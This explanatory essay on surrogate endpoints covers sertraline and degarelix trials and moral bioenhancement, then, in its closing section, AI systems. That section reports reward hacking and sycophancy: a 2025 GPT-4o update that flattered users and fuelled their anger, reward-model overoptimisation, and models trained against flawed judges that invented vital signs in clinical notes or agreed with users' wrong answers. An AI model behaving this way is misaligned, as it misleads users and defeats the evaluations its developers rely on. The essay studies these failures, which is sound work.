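Butler, Schofield and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders*, recruited men at three court complexes in Sydney who had at least one conviction for violence and scored high on an impulsiveness questionnaire. Thirty-four began taking sertraline, and 20 completed the three months, all of whom asked to stay on the drug. Scores fell by 35% for impulsivity, 63% for anger, 62% for depression and 51% for assault. The fall in the assault score doesn't mean that the men attacked half as many people.

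The scores could have fallen for several reasons besides sertraline. The men knew they were taking a drug that was supposed to calm them. They joined the study while in trouble with the courts, and their lives may have settled down afterwards. The 14 who left may also have been doing worse than the rest. If the impulsivity of those 14 didn't change, the average fall among everyone who started would have been about 21%, not 35%.

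Choosing men for their high scores also produces a fall, because some of them were having an unusually bad week and will score lower next time whatever happens. A textbook formula gives the size of this effect:

$$\text{expected fall} = (1 - R) \times (\text{score} - \text{group average})$$

*R* is the questionnaire's reliability. If a man scores 85, men like him average 70, and the reliability is 0.8, his score should drop by 3 points without treatment. That is much less than a third of 85, so this effect can't by itself account for the pilot result, but it adds to the other causes.

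The researchers drew a sensible conclusion, that the drug was worth testing in a properly sized randomised trial.

### The placebo-controlled trial

The trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders using a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* (2013), lists reoffending as the main outcome and impulsivity and anger as secondary ones. So the investigators planned from the start to judge the drug by the men's conduct, even though the results on impulsivity and anger scores had been more exciting.

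*Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in men who had at least two convictions for violence and scored 70 or more on the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale. All the men first took sertraline for four weeks, so the investigators could see who tolerated it and would keep appointments. The investigators then randomly assigned 319 men to continue on 100 mg a day and 311 to switch to placebo, both for 12 months. Neither the men nor the nurses knew who was taking which. The investigators counted offences by matching the men's names to a state database of convictions.

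| | Sertraline (319 men) | Placebo (311 men) | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent offence within 12 months | 72 (22.6%) | 70 (22.5%) | Relative risk 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| Domestic violence offence within 12 months | 61 (19.1%) | 77 (24.8%) | Relative risk 0.77 (0.57 to 1.04) |
| Domestic violence offence within 24 months | 90 (28.2%) | 111 (35.7%) | Relative risk 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99) |
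| Average change in impulsiveness score | −17.7 | −18.9 | Difference 1.2 (−2.0 to 4.5) |
| Average change in anger, irritability and assault score | −25.1 | −25.4 | Difference 0.2 (−5.9 to 6.3) |

At week 22, questionnaire scores for impulsiveness had fallen by about a fifth in both groups, from a typical starting score of 85, and the combined score for anger, irritability and assault had fallen by about a third, from 72. Without the placebo group, these falls would have looked like large benefits of sertraline, as the falls in the pilot had.

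All participants took sertraline for four weeks before randomisation, and Butler and colleagues measured the change in scores from before that period. The placebo group's improvement might therefore include a lasting benefit from those weeks. Only a third group that never took sertraline could have ruled this out.

The investigators make a stronger claim in a University of Newcastle article for the public, *antidepressant could help tackle domestic violence*. They report that anger fell by 35% and impulsivity by 20% in the first four weeks, and say this demonstrates the drug's "direct impact" because most of the trial's other support had not yet had time to take full effect. But nobody was on placebo during those weeks, so the evidence has the same weakness as the pilot.

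Later scores also make it less likely that sertraline caused the early fall. That fall was 20% from 85, or 17 points. By week 22 the placebo group had been off sertraline for about five months, and their scores were still 19 points below where they had started. If the drug had caused the early fall, one would expect at least some of it to reverse. This isn't conclusive, because the men who returned questionnaires may have been the ones doing well.

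### Was this a surrogate paradox?

Sertraline's apparent effect on the scores disappeared once there was a placebo group to compare with. ReINVEST is therefore not an example of the surrogate paradox, which requires a drug to improve the surrogate.

The trial also provides very little evidence about whether impulsiveness scores are a good surrogate for violence. Sertraline's effects on the score and on offending were both close to zero. A drug that does nothing would produce this result whether the surrogate was perfect or useless. To test the surrogate, researchers would need drugs that change the score more than placebo does.

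The trial does show that a large fall in scores is poor evidence for a drug when there is no control group. This would be true even if impulsiveness scores predicted violence perfectly.

### How much could the trial have missed?

The investigators had hoped to cut violent reoffending from 33% to 21%, a relative risk of 0.64. The lower end of the confidence interval is 0.75, so the trial rules out an effect that large from *prescribing* sertraline to men like these, but leaves open a worthwhile effect in men who take it.

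Many of the men did not take their tablets consistently. The investigators counted a man as adherent if he took his tablets at least five days a week, and by week 10 only 58% of each group did. By 12 months the figure was about 25%, and that relies partly on the men's own pill counts. The original sample size calculation had allowed for only 3.8% not taking the drug as assigned. If sertraline cuts a man's risk by 36% while he takes it, as the investigators hoped, and the average man took it for half the year, the expected relative risk would be about 0.82, well inside the interval.

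The effect of prescribing the drug is arguably more useful to a court or a probation service than the effect of taking it, because a drug that men stop taking won't protect anyone. The effect of taking it matters more for the theory about serotonin and violence, but the trial does not establish what that effect is.

The questionnaire results are less reliable than the conviction results. Only 147 men on sertraline and 132 on placebo had impulsiveness scores at week 22, less than half of the 630 in the trial. The investigators could check convictions for all 630, including men who had stopped answering the phone. Unusually, this made the final outcome easier to measure than the scores.

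Convictions miss attacks that nobody reports or that prosecutors can't prove, and Akpanekpo and colleagues note that this is a particular problem with domestic violence. The database also covers only New South Wales. Neither the men nor their partners knew who was on sertraline, so these gaps should affect both groups about equally and probably didn't bias the comparison much. But they leave fewer recorded offences, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

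The "violent" category is broad too. It includes robbery and dangerous or negligent acts that endanger people, and a drug for impulsive anger might not affect a planned robbery.

### Fewer domestic violence offences

The most encouraging result is that fewer men on sertraline committed domestic violence offences. At 12 months the difference could easily be due to chance. At 24 months it was just statistically significant (P = 0.045), but the investigators decided only after the trial was over to analyse offending at 24 months. Their public article calls both reductions significant and describes the overall approach, which combined the drug with support, as "proven".

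The 24-month figure includes everyone who had already offended in the first year, so it doesn't independently confirm the 12-month result. Sixteen fewer men had offended on sertraline than on placebo by 12 months, and 21 fewer by 24 months, so the second year added only five to the difference. Butler and colleagues say they specified domestic violence as an outcome in advance, but it is not among the 11 secondary outcomes in the registry entry, which was last updated in January 2022.

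Some details fit a real effect. The relative risk at 24 months was 0.70 among men who took their tablets more regularly and 0.91 among those who took them least, although this difference could be chance. Men on sertraline were also less likely to report drinking at week 22 (37% against 48%), but only about 45% of the men answered.

The result is harder to reconcile with the trial's main finding. About half of domestic violence offences also count as violent offences, and the category also includes breaches of protection orders and damage to property. If sertraline prevented domestic assaults, total violent offences should have fallen too, unless other violence increased. The drug may have prevented mainly breaches and damage, or the difference may be due to chance.

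The investigators suggest that domestic violence is more often an emotional reaction than other violence is, and that sertraline calms such reactions. But anger scores fell no further on sertraline than on placebo. So if the drug does reduce domestic violence, the questionnaires did not detect it, much as the laboratory markers did not detect the benefit of interferon gamma.

A new trial with domestic violence as its main outcome would be worthwhile, but the evidence is too weak to justify offering men sertraline for this purpose outside a trial.

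### What the men on placebo received

Men on sertraline and men on placebo got the same support. The trial team phoned them every week, saw them every month, ran a 24-hour crisis line, sometimes went to court with them, and referred them to doctors, lawyers and other services. Butler and colleagues argue that this support probably reduced offending in both groups and left less for the drug to prevent.

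In August 2026, Akpanekpo and colleagues tried to measure the effect of taking part in the trial. They compared 285 men on placebo with 149 who started the four weeks of sertraline but were never randomised. Over 12 months, the placebo group committed 31 violent offences per 100 man-years in the community, and the other men committed 55. For domestic violence, the figures were 38 and 97. After adjusting for criminal record, psychiatric history and other differences, the researchers estimated that taking part was associated with 37% fewer violent offences and 50% fewer domestic violence offences.

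This comparison isn't randomised, and the two groups already differed. Most of the men who never reached randomisation had lost touch with the team, lost interest or been in further trouble with the law. A man who keeps his appointments for a month probably has a steadier life than one who doesn't, and would offend less even without the drug. Similarly, the CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were at lower risk to begin with.

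The researchers calculated that such a hidden difference would have to be associated with both taking part and offending by a factor of about 2.6 each to explain the whole estimate for violent offences. But the estimate is imprecise, and a factor of about 1.2 would be enough to make it statistically compatible with no effect. Stable housing could plausibly have associations that strong. For domestic violence, the corresponding factors are 3.4 and 1.9, so a hidden difference is less likely to explain that result.

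The support may well have helped, and a trial that randomly assigned men to receive it or not could settle whether it did. The comparison of sertraline with placebo is fair either way, and it measures what the drug adds for men who already have someone to call.

### A trial judged by a risk score

A Swedish trial of a different drug had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that cuts testosterone to castration levels within three days. The participants were 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had sought help for it, and each received a dose of degarelix or placebo.

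The main outcome was a risk score from 0 to 15, not a count of offences. A small, short trial would have had almost no chance of detecting a difference in convictions, especially if only 1% of people who sexually abuse children are prosecuted, as an estimate cited by the researchers suggests. No validated risk measure existed for men without convictions, so the researchers created their own. It gave up to three points each for paedophilic disorder, sexual preoccupation, poor self-control, low empathy and the man's own estimate of what he might do if he could avoid being caught.

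After two weeks, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo. Because it included a placebo group, the trial gave better evidence of an effect on the score than the sertraline pilot did. But 22 of 25 men on degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one of 26 on placebo, so many could probably guess what they had received. Those guesses could have influenced the score, which relied mainly on what the men said about themselves.

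The improvement also came mostly from the two sexual parts of the score. One of these, sexual preoccupation, partly measures libido, which degarelix is expected to lower. Empathy and self-control did not improve compared with placebo. Less desire may well mean less abuse, a more direct link than the one from serotonin to violence. But Landgren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the score against actual abuse, and that the drug fell short of the five-point reduction they had set in advance as clinically significant.

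Two men on degarelix were hospitalized with suicidal thoughts, compared with none on placebo. One of them had such thoughts before the injection, and two cases are too few to show that the drug was the cause. The risk score would not have shown this harm even if the drug had caused it.

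## What would surrogate rules demand of a moral enhancement trial?

No laboratory moral score comes close to meeting medicine's standards for a surrogate endpoint. To meet them, researchers would have to specify the final outcome, the population and the class of intervention. They would then have to show, across several trials, that drugs which improve the score more also improve conduct more. They would also have to monitor for harm outside the target trait. After any early approval, they would have to run a confirmatory trial and withdraw the drug if that trial failed.

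Nobody seems to have published an application of these rules to moral enhancers, so specialists have not had a chance to criticise the argument. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, comes closest, with three standards: a proposal should be coherent and effective, should not conflict with basic moral values, and should be compatible with equality and justice. Kudlek applies them to a hypothetical person, Jane, who is planning a terrorist attack and takes a treatment to strengthen her altruism and sense of justice. The treatment has worked if she calls off the attack, and has backfired if she becomes more devoted to her cause. Surrogate rules are a way to find out which outcome is more likely before anyone treats a person like Jane.

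### Which outcome would count as an improvement?

Everyone involved in CAST agreed that patient deaths were bad, but people agree much less about what makes someone morally better. Suppose a drug makes people less angry. They may commit fewer assaults, but they may also be less likely to protest against a corrupt government or report an abusive employer. Even if an anger score predicted all of this perfectly, people would still disagree about whether the drug had improved anyone. Like a medical surrogate, a moral score can fail to predict the outcomes that matter, but it can also accurately predict behavior that isn't morally better.

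The literature on moral enhancement describes many traits that are good in one setting and bad in another. Specker and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of 85 articles, cite Sarah Chan and John Harris's example of a passenger who has to use force against a hijacker while on a drug that makes people averse to harming others. Levy, Douglas and colleagues (2014), in *Are You Morally Modified?*, point out that we would not want judges and jurors to be extremely reluctant to impose harm, though we might value that in a social worker. Shook and Giordano (2017), in *Moral Bioenhancement for Social Welfare*, ask how much less pay an employee should accept from her boss after a treatment has made her less selfish.

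A measure of overall goodness would not avoid this problem. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, compare two ways to build one. Researchers can choose the traits and their weights, but then the measure reflects their own values. Or they can ask people to rate someone's morality from 0 to 100, but then two people who both answer 70 may mean quite different things. If a drug makes people 10 points kinder and 10 points less honest, their overall score rises if kindness counts double, falls if honesty does, and stays the same if the two count equally. Sun and Schwitzgebel think a single trait such as compassion or honesty is less difficult to measure, though still hard.

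Medicine has disagreements like this too. Darbepoetin prevented transfusions in some kidney patients and caused strokes in others, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was worth it. But each patient faced both the benefit and the risk, so they could decide for themselves. Many of the benefits and harms of a moral enhancer fall on other people, who may have different values and haven't been asked.

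The philosopher David DeGrazia suggests sticking to changes that competing moral views all count as improvements. In a trial, that probably means a narrow outcome such as unprovoked assaults. Specker and colleagues report the objection that crime and immorality differ, since plenty of lies are legal and some illegal acts may not be wrong. That is a good reason to say only that a drug that passed such a trial prevents assaults, and to leave open whether it makes anyone more moral.

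### Which people, and which drug?

A treatment that corrects an unusual defect may not help other people. *Moral Neuroenhancement* describes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that a drug might safely supply the empathy a psychopath lacks, but that raising an ordinary person above the normal range is more likely to go wrong because it requires adjusting several dispositions in balance. Terbeck and Francis cite a review in which SSRIs improved mood in severe depression but not in mild or moderate depression. Evidence from violent offenders would therefore be a poor basis for treating the public.

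The class of drug matters because drugs that work in different ways can move the same moral score. Citalopram acts on serotonin. Propranolol, a heart drug that doctors also prescribe for anxiety, blocks receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline. Terbeck and Francis describe an experiment in which a single dose of propranolol made volunteers less accepting of harm in dilemmas like the footbridge, as citalopram had. If a later trial showed that citalopram made people less violent, that would be weak evidence that propranolol does too.

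### Trials that measure both score and conduct

To establish trial-level surrogacy, researchers need several trials that measure both the score and the conduct, so they can test whether a treatment's effect on the score predicts its effect on the conduct. ReINVEST measured both and found that sertraline changed neither impulsiveness scores nor violent offending compared with placebo. A single trial with effects close to zero on both measures can't establish how the two effects are related.

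A usable graph would need many large trials. Suppose a drug cut the share of such men who commit a violent offence within a year by a fifth, from 22.5% to 18%. By the formula used earlier for blood pressure and strokes, a trial would need about 1,250 men per arm to detect this, four times as many as ReINVEST had. Meeting IQWiG's cut-off for a valid surrogate would take about 15 such trials, with 37,500 men repeatedly convicted of violence, even if the observed correlation between effects were 0.95. The trials would also have to test drugs that change the score by clearly different amounts, and nobody has such drugs.

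Small laboratory studies can't fill the gap. Crockett, in *The Neuroscience of Moral Decision Making*, says that chemical changes have very small effects on behaviour, so the published studies are probably too small and many of their positive findings are probably false. Terbeck and Francis report that researchers ran more than 800 animal studies on one class of possible anxiety drugs before testing it in humans.

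Some of the data could come at little extra cost from the kinds of trials researchers already run. *Moral Neuroenhancement* mentions tests of ADHD drugs and lithium against aggression in violent offenders and in children with conduct disorder. If researchers added an economic game and a questionnaire to such trials and then checked official records of what participants did, each trial would provide one data point for comparing a drug's effect on test scores with its effect on behavior.

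### Harm outside the target trait

Specker and colleagues found that the debate had paid remarkably little attention to safety. The bioethicists Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine did consider it in their review of four kinds of drug and three kinds of brain stimulation, which BioEdge's *Moral enhancement won’t work, claim bioethicists* summarises. They concluded that moral enhancement is neither feasible nor wise. Dubljević says many of the methods have some effect but are "blunt instruments".

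| Drug | Effect that might look like moral improvement | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin | More trust within one's own group | Less cooperation with outsiders |
| SSRIs | Less aggression | Serious side effects, including a higher risk of suicide |
| Beta blockers such as propranolol | Less implicit racial bias | Weaker emotional responses of every kind |
| Amphetamines | More motivation to act | More motivation for bad acts too, and a risk of addiction |

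Some entries in the middle column are doubtful. For example, a larger study did not replicate oxytocin's effect on trust, and sertraline reduced violent men's anger no more than placebo did. The reviewers found no evidence that deep brain stimulation affects moral conduct, and *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Darby and Pascual-Leone, 2017) warns that non-invasive methods could make conduct worse in some situations.

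Terbeck and Francis argue that there will probably never be a drug without side effects, because each brain network does many jobs. They are very likely right, but every heart drug has side effects too, and some of those drugs are still worth taking. A trial therefore needs to detect the harm so that we can weigh it against the benefit.

A medical trial can catch unexpected harm by counting deaths from every cause among its patients. With a moral enhancer, the people who suffer may not be in the trial. In one experiment that Levy and colleagues describe, volunteers on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a group if that person was of a different race. On placebo, race made no difference. The drug had made volunteers more reluctant to sacrifice people of their own race without changing how they treated others, so a researcher who asked about potential victims of only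 one race would have missed the bias. A proper trial would have to collect evidence from partners, colleagues and police records, and count offences and complaints of every type.

A drug can also harm recipients because it works. *Moral enhancement and the good life* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people so eager to save others that they kill themselves to donate their organs. A more realistic danger is that trusting people are easier to cheat. Levy and colleagues cite a study in which people on oxytocin continued to trust partners who had repeatedly betrayed them.

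### How large would the confirmatory trial be?

Violent offences are common among men like those in ReINVEST, but rare in the general population. Suppose 1.0% of people commit a certain offence each year and a drug lowers this to 0.8%. The number of people needed in each arm, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(0.0099 + 0.0079)}{0.002^2} \approx 35{,}000$$

So 70,000 people would have to take a tablet every day for a year. If half of those on the drug stopped immediately, the difference between the arms would shrink to 0.1 percentage points, and the trial would need nearly 150,000 people per arm. Dropout on that scale is plausible, since only about a quarter of the men in ReINVEST were still taking their tablets regularly after 12 months.

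The numbers soon become absurdly large as the event gets rarer. Each row assumes that the drug prevents a fifth of the events and that everyone takes it.

| People who commit the act each year without the drug | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 22.5% | 1,250 |
| 1% | 35,000 |
| One in a million | 350 million |
| One in 100 million | 35 billion |

A longer trial helps, because ten years of follow-up cuts the number by roughly ten. It doesn't help enough for the last two rows.

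The last rule, to withdraw a drug that fails, is also harder to apply to moral enhancement. Regulators could refuse to approve sertraline for violent offending, but doctors could still prescribe it to violent men because it would remain on sale for depression. Some other proposed enhancements, such as choosing embryos for genes linked to virtue, would be irreversible.

*Moral Neuroenhancement* reports co-author Thomas Douglas's defence of less permanent methods. He argues that psychiatrists use blunt drugs to produce subtle changes, and we accept this as long as they proceed carefully and can reverse course. The comparison is fair for a drug that someone can stop taking. But whereas a depressed patient who feels worse will usually say so, a person whose conscience has become duller may be the last to notice.

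### Could a moral enhancer get accelerated approval?

A confirmatory trial would be impossible for the rarest acts. Accelerated approval also requires a serious condition, which a healthy person who could be kinder doesn't have. One critic in Specker and colleagues' review points out that we have not yet classified a lack of virtue as a disease. Violent offenders with severe impulsiveness might qualify, as might men with paedophilic disorder who ask for help.

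But regulators would gain little from using a surrogate for violent offenders, because trials like ReINVEST can count convictions within a year. A surrogate is most useful when the final outcome is rare or slow to appear, which is also when a moral score would be hardest to validate. Researchers could try to validate a score in offenders and then apply it to the public, much as doctors learn something about people at lower risk of a stroke from trials in people at high risk. That works for blood pressure because the same physical process causes strokes in both groups, but it is doubtful that violence has the same causes in offenders and the public.

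A drug must also be safer if its recipients are healthy. A cancer patient may accept a drug that kills one user in 1,000, but a healthy person who takes it for other people's benefit has much less reason to accept that risk. A trial with 3,000 people on such a drug would have a 5% chance of recording no deaths from it, yet the drug would kill 10,000 people if 10 million took it.

### The argument from urgency

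The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think humanity may not have time for ordinary caution. According to Kudlek's summary of their argument, which they first made in 2008, human moral psychology evolved in conditions very unlike today's and leaves us caring most about the near future and the people close to us. But technology has given us the power to destroy ourselves, and small groups are increasingly able to cause disasters. Persson and Savulescu consider moral education important but insufficient, so they think we urgently need to find out whether biological methods can strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

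This is mainly an argument for research, and Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that much more research is needed. The surrogate rules don't count against it. But someone could go further and argue that if catastrophe is close, we should use a promising drug before anyone has proved that it works. AIDS patients made a good case of this kind in the 1980s.

The inequality used earlier to weigh accelerated approval shows where the similarity ends. Trials of AIDS drugs could count deaths, so a bad drug would not stay on sale for long. No trial can count the catastrophes that worry Persson and Savulescu. A good drug and a bad one would look the same and stay in use equally long, so the two lengths of time in the inequality cancel. If *p* is the chance that the drug works, *B* the yearly benefit of a good drug and *H* the yearly harm of a bad one, early release is then worthwhile if

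$$p \times B > (1 - p) \times H$$

The argument has some force because, if the drug might save civilisation and the worst it can do is cause some illness, *B* is vastly larger than *H* and even a very small chance of success is enough. But *H* may be vast too. A drug that makes people more trusting and less aggressive might also make it easier for a tyrant to rule them, and one that strengthens loyalty within groups might make wars more likely. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the drug must be more likely to help than to hurt, and laboratory scores can't show that. The urgency is therefore a reason to do the research quickly, but not to accept weaker evidence.

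The "morally corrupt minority" that Persson and Savulescu worry about would also be the least likely to volunteer for the drug. If a drug halved the risk of an attack among those who took it, but only 5% of would-be attackers did, attacks would fall by 2.5%, however many decent people took it too. Governments could make the drug compulsory, but they would then be forcing a drug of unproven benefit on everyone. Other critics doubt that individual morals are the main problem. Specker and colleagues cite David Wasserman, who stresses defective institutions, and Harris, who thinks better reasoning would protect us more than better motives.

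Persson and Savulescu's second worry, that ordinary people do too little about distant suffering and the environment, suits trials much better because donations and household energy use are common and easy to count. A trial with about 1,600 people per arm could detect a rise in donations of a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers could apply all the surrogate rules to the claim that a drug raises donations, and it would be a sensible place to start.

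### Medicines that people already take

Levy and colleagues think the debate about future moral enhancers has distracted people from the more pressing possibility that common medicines are already altering moral judgement and conduct, which hardly anyone has checked. The paper's seven authors include Sylvia Terbeck, who later wrote the sceptical chapter with Francis, and Savulescu.

Tens of millions of people have taken propranolol. In a laboratory test, one 40 mg dose reduced implicit racial bias compared with placebo. In other experiments, people on propranolol were more likely to say that a word had not been on a list they had seen earlier. A witness on the drug might therefore be slower to identify a suspect, which would protect some innocent people and let some guilty ones go. The combined contraceptive pill, which more than 100 million women use, may raise oxytocin. In Crockett and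 colleagues' study of painful shocks, levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, removed volunteers' usual preference for hurting themselves over hurting others, and a dose of citalopram nearly doubled what people would pay to spare others pain.

Levy and colleagues argue that small effects matter when many people take a drug, such as in close elections. If a tenth of voters take a drug and it moves one in 100 of them from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.2 percentage points. That would decide only a very few elections.

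*Disease, Normality and Current Pharmacological Moral Modification* summarises and answers a response from Crockett. She warned that patients may react differently from healthy volunteers, and that months of treatment may have different effects from a single dose. An antidepressant may also restore a patient's serotonin to normal but push a healthy person's above normal. Levy and colleagues accept the need for caution but reply that if one dose affects a system involved in moral judgement, that is some evidence that long use does too. They add that many people on antidepressants may have nothing wrong with their serotonin, and that plenty of healthy people take the contraceptive pill. They also question whether normal is good enough. Nearly everyone agrees that severe depression is bad, but people disagree about when to accept an unfair offer.

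That last reply is convincing, but overall the evidence favors Crockett. If a laboratory score is too weak to show that a drug improves conduct, it is also too weak to show that a drug has changed the conduct of millions of patients. The case about the pill depends on three steps, from the pill to oxytocin, from oxytocin to trust in a game, and from the game to ordinary life. The second step failed when researchers repeated it. Levy and colleagues suggest that we might discourage medically unnecessary SSRI use among people whose role requires them to punish, but it is much too early to do so.

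Their call for monitoring is still right, because some medicines do change how people behave. Pramipexole, another drug for Parkinson's disease, causes compulsive gambling in some patients. Doctors established this without an economic game, and researchers should look for such effects in patients' lives. These drugs have known medical benefits, so a suspicion based on laboratory scores justifies studying them but not withdrawing them.

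### Should moral education meet the same standard?

Parents and schools try to improve children's morals every day without having to run a trial with 70,000 people first. DeGrazia and Mark Walker, another defender of moral enhancement, argue that this is a double standard. Teachers can instil the wrong values too. Harris and Chan, in a passage that *Normal Human Variation* quotes, call education, example, moral reasoning and the influence of parents and peers the most reliable moral enhancers we have. They may be right, but a school that judges its ethics course by a questionnaire on the last day, with no comparison group, has evidence as weak as the sertraline pilot's.

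There are good reasons to treat drugs more strictly in other ways. Lessons don't carry a risk of heart damage. Every child gets some moral upbringing, so a trial of moral education can't have an untreated arm and can only compare one approach with another. The philosopher Robert Sparrow also argues that a teacher and a pupil meet as moral equals, whereas someone who alters another person's brain treats that person as an object. This overstates how much small children get to argue back. *Moral Neuroenhancement* notes that adults often instil values in children before giving any reasons for them. But adults can give the reasons later, and a grown child can reject them.

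These differences justify a higher standard of safety for drugs, but schools that make the same claim still need just as much proof. A school that says its new course reduces bullying, for example, should count incidents of bullying.

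## Have AI systems scored better on tests while serving people worse?

At least one has, according to its developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT. The new version did well on the company's tests, and users who tried it liked it. But it also flattered people and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In a randomised study of medical advice, language models did well on their own, but people who used them did no better than people who looked things up for themselves. Neither case is as clear as CAST, because nobody counted how many people were harmed.

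### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its answers to prompts and adjusting the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and describes the checks the company made before release.

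| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evals | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B tests, which give different users different versions | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it |
| Safety evals | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
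| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the expert testers who had doubts were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI relied on the good test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

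The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its later account, several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from training the model with and without each change.

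Unlike the sertraline pilot, the A/B test had a comparison group, but its outcome measure was flawed. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to check it, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would pass. CAST would have had the same flaw if its outcome had been extra heartbeats.

The episode resembles a surrogate paradox. User approval usually goes with better answers (OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down tends to mean something went wrong), yet approval rose while the model got worse. But OpenAI based its conclusion that the model was worse on the model's behaviour, including validating people's doubts and fuelling their anger. The company published no figures on what users did as a result, so the size of the harm is unknown. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, 2,500 times as many people as were taking encainide or flecainide in America, so even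 a rare harm could have affected many people in four days.

### What happens when training pursues a score

People can't rate every answer a model gives in training, so developers ask them to pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and train a second model to predict their choices. This *reward model* gives each answer a score that stands in for human judgment. In *overoptimisation*, training pushes the score so high that the true quality of the answers begins to fall after initially rising.

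Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall. The simplest method they studied is to have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The gain in true quality over an average answer followed the curve

$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

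Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the top-scoring answer out of about 150 gives the largest gain, 1 point. The top-scoring answer out of 22,000 gives 0.75, and the one out of 24 million is no better than an answer picked at random, even though its reward-model score is the highest of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model instead of picking among its answers, gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

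Random error in the score can't fully explain the fall, so something else was going wrong at high scores. If the score were quality plus ordinary random error, the answers with the highest scores would be worse than their scores suggested, just as men chosen for a very high impulsiveness score tend to score lower next time. But answers with higher scores would still be better on average.

Bigger reward models, trained on more comparisons, gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A penalty for differing from the original model did not improve the trade-off in these experiments, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

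The experiment also relied on a surrogate. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues defined "true quality" as the score from another, larger reward model. Their curve therefore shows how a score diverges from the judgments it was trained to predict, but does not directly measure the effects on people. This matters for GPT-4o because a reward model that predicted thumbs-ups perfectly would show no overoptimisation by this definition, but could still train a model to flatter users.

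### Finding the errors before training does

To guard against overoptimisation, developers usually keep collecting human ratings of the model's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them, which is slow and expensive. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a cheaper method for developers who can afford only a few expert labels.

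The difficulty is that a judge (a reward model, or a language model told to grade answers) can be right about nearly everything the model now produces and wrong about something rare. Training then makes the rare thing common. In the simplified model of training that the researchers use,

$$\text{odds of an answer after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{k \times \text{bonus}}$$

where *k* is how hard the training pushes and the bonus is how much more the judge awards that answer than the alternative. If a model gives a wrong answer 3% of the time, *k* is 4, and the judge awards the wrong answer one extra point, the odds rise 55-fold and the model is now wrong 63% of the time. An expert who checked 20 of the original answers would have had a better than even chance of seeing no wrong ones.

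The new method, called *envelope sampling*, starts with a version of the model optimised to score well with the flawed judge. Experts label a sample of that version's answers that gives extra weight to the less likely ones. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge before doing the real training.

In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors talking to patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave higher scores to notes that recorded vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, so the model could score well by inventing them. The researchers corrected the judge using either eight typical notes or eight envelope notes, then trained the model against each corrected judge.

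| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, judge corrected on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, judge corrected on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The completeness score went up in both cases. With typical notes, this is a small surrogate paradox, because the notes became more complete by the judge's standard but worse overall. This can happen without an unlucky choice of notes. If 1.6% of notes have three or more invented vital signs, a sample of eight will contain no such notes 88% of the time.

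A second experiment tested sycophancy. A user expressed belief in a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the judge rewarded the model for agreeing. The error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% when the researchers optimised the model against the judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, whereas 256 envelope labels cut it to 2.1%.

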